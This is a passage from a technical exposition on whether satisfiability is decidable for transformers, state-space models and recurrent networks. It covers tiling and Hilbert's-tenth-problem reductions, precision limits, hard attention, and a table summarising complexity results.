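
In the first layer, position p gives the highest score, 0, to every position whose sum is at most p. If there are m such positions, the average of the first-position mark over them is 1/m, because only position 0 has the mark. In the second layer, position p scores each position j by how close (j + 1)/m is to 1. The best match is j = m − 1, which is the row number. Position p also subtracts the sum stored at this j from p to get the column. For p = 4, we have m = 3, so the row is 2 and the column is 4 − 3 = 1.

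(The proof in the appendix numbers the positions from 1, which puts the first tile in row 1 instead of row 0. Numbering from 0, as in the main text, corrects this.)

The third layer compares neighbouring tiles. For a tile at position p in row r, the right neighbour is at p + 1 and the tile below is at p + r + 1. For example, position 2 is in row 1, so the tile below it is at 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. An attention score of −|t − j| is enough to read the vector at a calculated position t, since the score is highest at j = t. The feed-forward network checks whether each pair of tiles is allowed, and at the last position the fourth layer averages all errors. The transformer accepts only if the average is 0, so it accepts some word exactly when the tiling problem has a solution.

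### Limits on precision and length

Rounding prevents this construction only if the number of bits stays fixed. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that satisfiability remains undecidable for log-precision transformers, in which the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the word length n. The whole numbers in the construction are at most about n², so 2·log₂ n bits can store them. The fractions 1/m remain distinguishable because m is at most about √(2n). About 80 bits are enough for a word of a million symbols, and doubling the length requires four more. The state-space construction also works with log-precision, since a counter can't exceed n after n steps.

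With a fixed number of bits, satisfiability is in NEXP if the position encoding is periodic, meaning that it repeats after some number of positions. This holds whether the attention weights come from hardmax or from softmax, the smooth function that transformers normally use. Under these conditions, the embedding produces only finitely many different vectors, and positions that start with equal vectors have equal vectors after every layer. Any sufficiently long word contains a block that can be removed without changing any rounded average, and whose length is a multiple of the period, so the symbols after it keep their position vectors. Removing such blocks repeatedly shortens any accepted word to at most exponential length, and an algorithm can guess the shorter word and run the transformer on it.

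This bound counts the period as part of the instance size. If the position encoding can be any function, satisfiability is still decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, but it is NEXP-hard. The hardness proof requires the transformer to recognise an exponentially large position number, which would require an exponentially long period if the encoding were periodic. The paper therefore leaves open whether the NEXP bound for periodic encodings can be improved.

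Many language models have a maximum input length. Satisfiability with a length limit n is in NP if the instance gives n in unary, as a row of n marks, and in NEXP if it gives n in binary, as with a limit on the number of nodes in a graph. Both bounds are tight for every class of transformers that includes the one in the undecidability proof. For state-space models, the unary version is also NP-complete. The binary version is in NEXP and is PSPACE-hard for diagonal models.

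### Transformers without positions

The tiling construction relies on hardmax to select individual positions, which softmax cannot do exactly. Softmax gives a position with score s a weight proportional to eˢ. If one position scores 10 points more than all others, it gets 96% of the weight in a word of 1,000 symbols, but only 2% in a word of a million. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) therefore multiplies all scores by log n, where n is the word's length, and notes that scaling of this kind is necessary to select specific positions in words of any length. With this scaling, even a lead of 2 points gives the selected position almost all the weight in the million-symbol word.

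*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that satisfiability is undecidable even for transformers with two attention layers that give every position equal weight. Softmax and hardmax are identical in this case, because both turn n equal scores into weights of 1/n. The transformers also have no position encoding, so the result can depend only on how many times each symbol occurs.

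The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, as does the work of Benedikt and colleagues on graphs. We can check a product using averages. The numbers of x, y and z symbols in a word represent three variables, and an end marker occurs exactly once. For example, the word for testing 2·3 = 6 has two y's, three z's, six x's and the marker, so its length is n = 12.

- The first layer computes the fraction of each symbol. It gives 3/12 for z and 1/12 for the marker.
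- Each y-position then stores the fraction of z, and all other positions store 0. The average in the second layer is 2·(3/12)/12 = 6/144.
- Each x-position stores the fraction of the marker, and the average is 6·(1/12)/12 = 6/144.

The two averages are equal exactly when x = y·z. The storing step computes ReLU(f + Y − 1), where f is a fraction and Y is 1 at y-positions and 0 elsewhere. The result is f at y-positions and 0 everywhere else, because f is at most 1.

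If the equation fails, the two averages differ by at least 1/n², which the second layer can also compute from the marker. The transformer subtracts the difference from 1/n² and accepts if the result is positive. With five x-symbols instead of six, n is 11, the averages are 6/121 and 5/121, and the result is 1/121 − 1/121 = 0. The other equations in Hilbert's problem need only sums, so one transformer can check the whole system. According to Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, log-precision is enough for their main results.

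### Hard attention and very long witnesses

Satisfiability becomes decidable if each position can copy only one other position's vector instead of averaging several. In unique hard attention, each position selects the single highest-scoring position, and a fixed rule breaks ties by choosing the leftmost or rightmost one. Masking can restrict the choice to earlier positions. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) shows that such transformers accept exactly the sets of words that can be described with "or", "not" and concatenation, but without unlimited repetition. A finite automaton can recognise any such set, so a complete verifier exists.

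*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with masking but no position encoding. This means the problem is among the hardest that can be solved with an exponential amount of memory, a class that contains NEXP. The upper bound holds for any rational weights, and the lower bound holds even if all values are integers with a fixed number of bits.

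For the upper bound, a copied vector needs no more bits than the original, so every value in the computation has polynomially many bits, however long the word is. One can therefore translate the transformer into a linear temporal logic formula of at most exponential length and decide its satisfiability in memory polynomial in that length.

The lower bound uses another tiling problem, with 2^N columns and any number of rows. Each tile in the word has its column number next to it in binary, so the transformer needs no position numbers. For N = 2, two rows might look like this:

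```
00 a   01 b   10 a   11 c   00 b   01 b   10 c   11 a
```

To compare the second tile in column 10 with the tile in the previous row, the transformer attends to the rightmost earlier tile with the same column number. The attention score is highest when all N bits of the column numbers agree, and the tie-breaking rule selects the rightmost match.

The shortest word that such a transformer accepts can be extremely long. A Turing machine that counts through all values of a binary number with 2^n digits needs at least 2^(2^n) steps, and the rows of a tiling can represent these steps. A transformer of size polynomial in n can therefore have a shortest accepted word of at least this length, which is about 4 billion symbols for n = 5 and about 10^308 for n = 10. A recurrent network with fixed precision would need to be exponentially larger to match this, because the length of its shortest accepted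 word is at most exponential in its size.

The NEXP bound of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange for periodic positions doesn't contradict this, because their transformers have no masking and can't select the most recent match. The tie-breaking rule also matters, since Bergsträßer and colleagues show that satisfiability is in NEXP if each position attends only to earlier ones and always chooses the leftmost match. They leave open how succinct fixed-precision softmax transformers are, and point out that transformers have few equivalents of the practical tools for feed-forward networks.

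The table below lists the results for words of unlimited length. "Log" means the number of bits grows logarithmically with word length.

| Network | Position information | Precision | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| recurrent, ReLU | order of reading | exact | undecidable |
| state-space model | order of reading | exact or log | undecidable |
| state-space model, diagonal | order of reading | fixed, at least 6 bits | PSPACE-complete |
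| transformer, hardmax | position number and sum | exact or log | undecidable |
| transformer, equal weights | none | exact or log | undecidable |
| transformer, softmax or hardmax | periodic | fixed | in NEXP |
| transformer, softmax or hardmax | any function | fixed | decidable, NEXP-hard |
| transformer, unique hard attention | masking only | exact or fixed | EXPSPACE-complete |

### Order in sequences and in graphs

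A position encoding gives a transformer information that a GNN has to verify. Sälzer and Lange's graph classifiers need many conditions to exclude separate rings and false position numbers. Neither can occur in a sequence, because the embedding assigns the numbers, so the transformer in the tiling proof only has to check the tiles and the shape of the triangle.

Reachability is decidable for ReLU graph classifiers on graphs of bounded degree if the labels come from a finite set. The transformers in the tiling proof also take words made of symbols from a finite set, but reachability is still undecidable for them because the embedding adds an unbounded number to each symbol.

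Recurrent networks don't need position numbers, because they process the symbols in order. If a word is drawn as a path of coloured nodes, a recurrent network carries its state from one end to the other, whereas the neighbour sums in a GNN carry information only as many steps as the GNN has layers.

Transformers without position information cannot use the order of their input. They also have no structure to check, so they can multiply two counts without the edge checks that a GNN with truncated ReLU needs.
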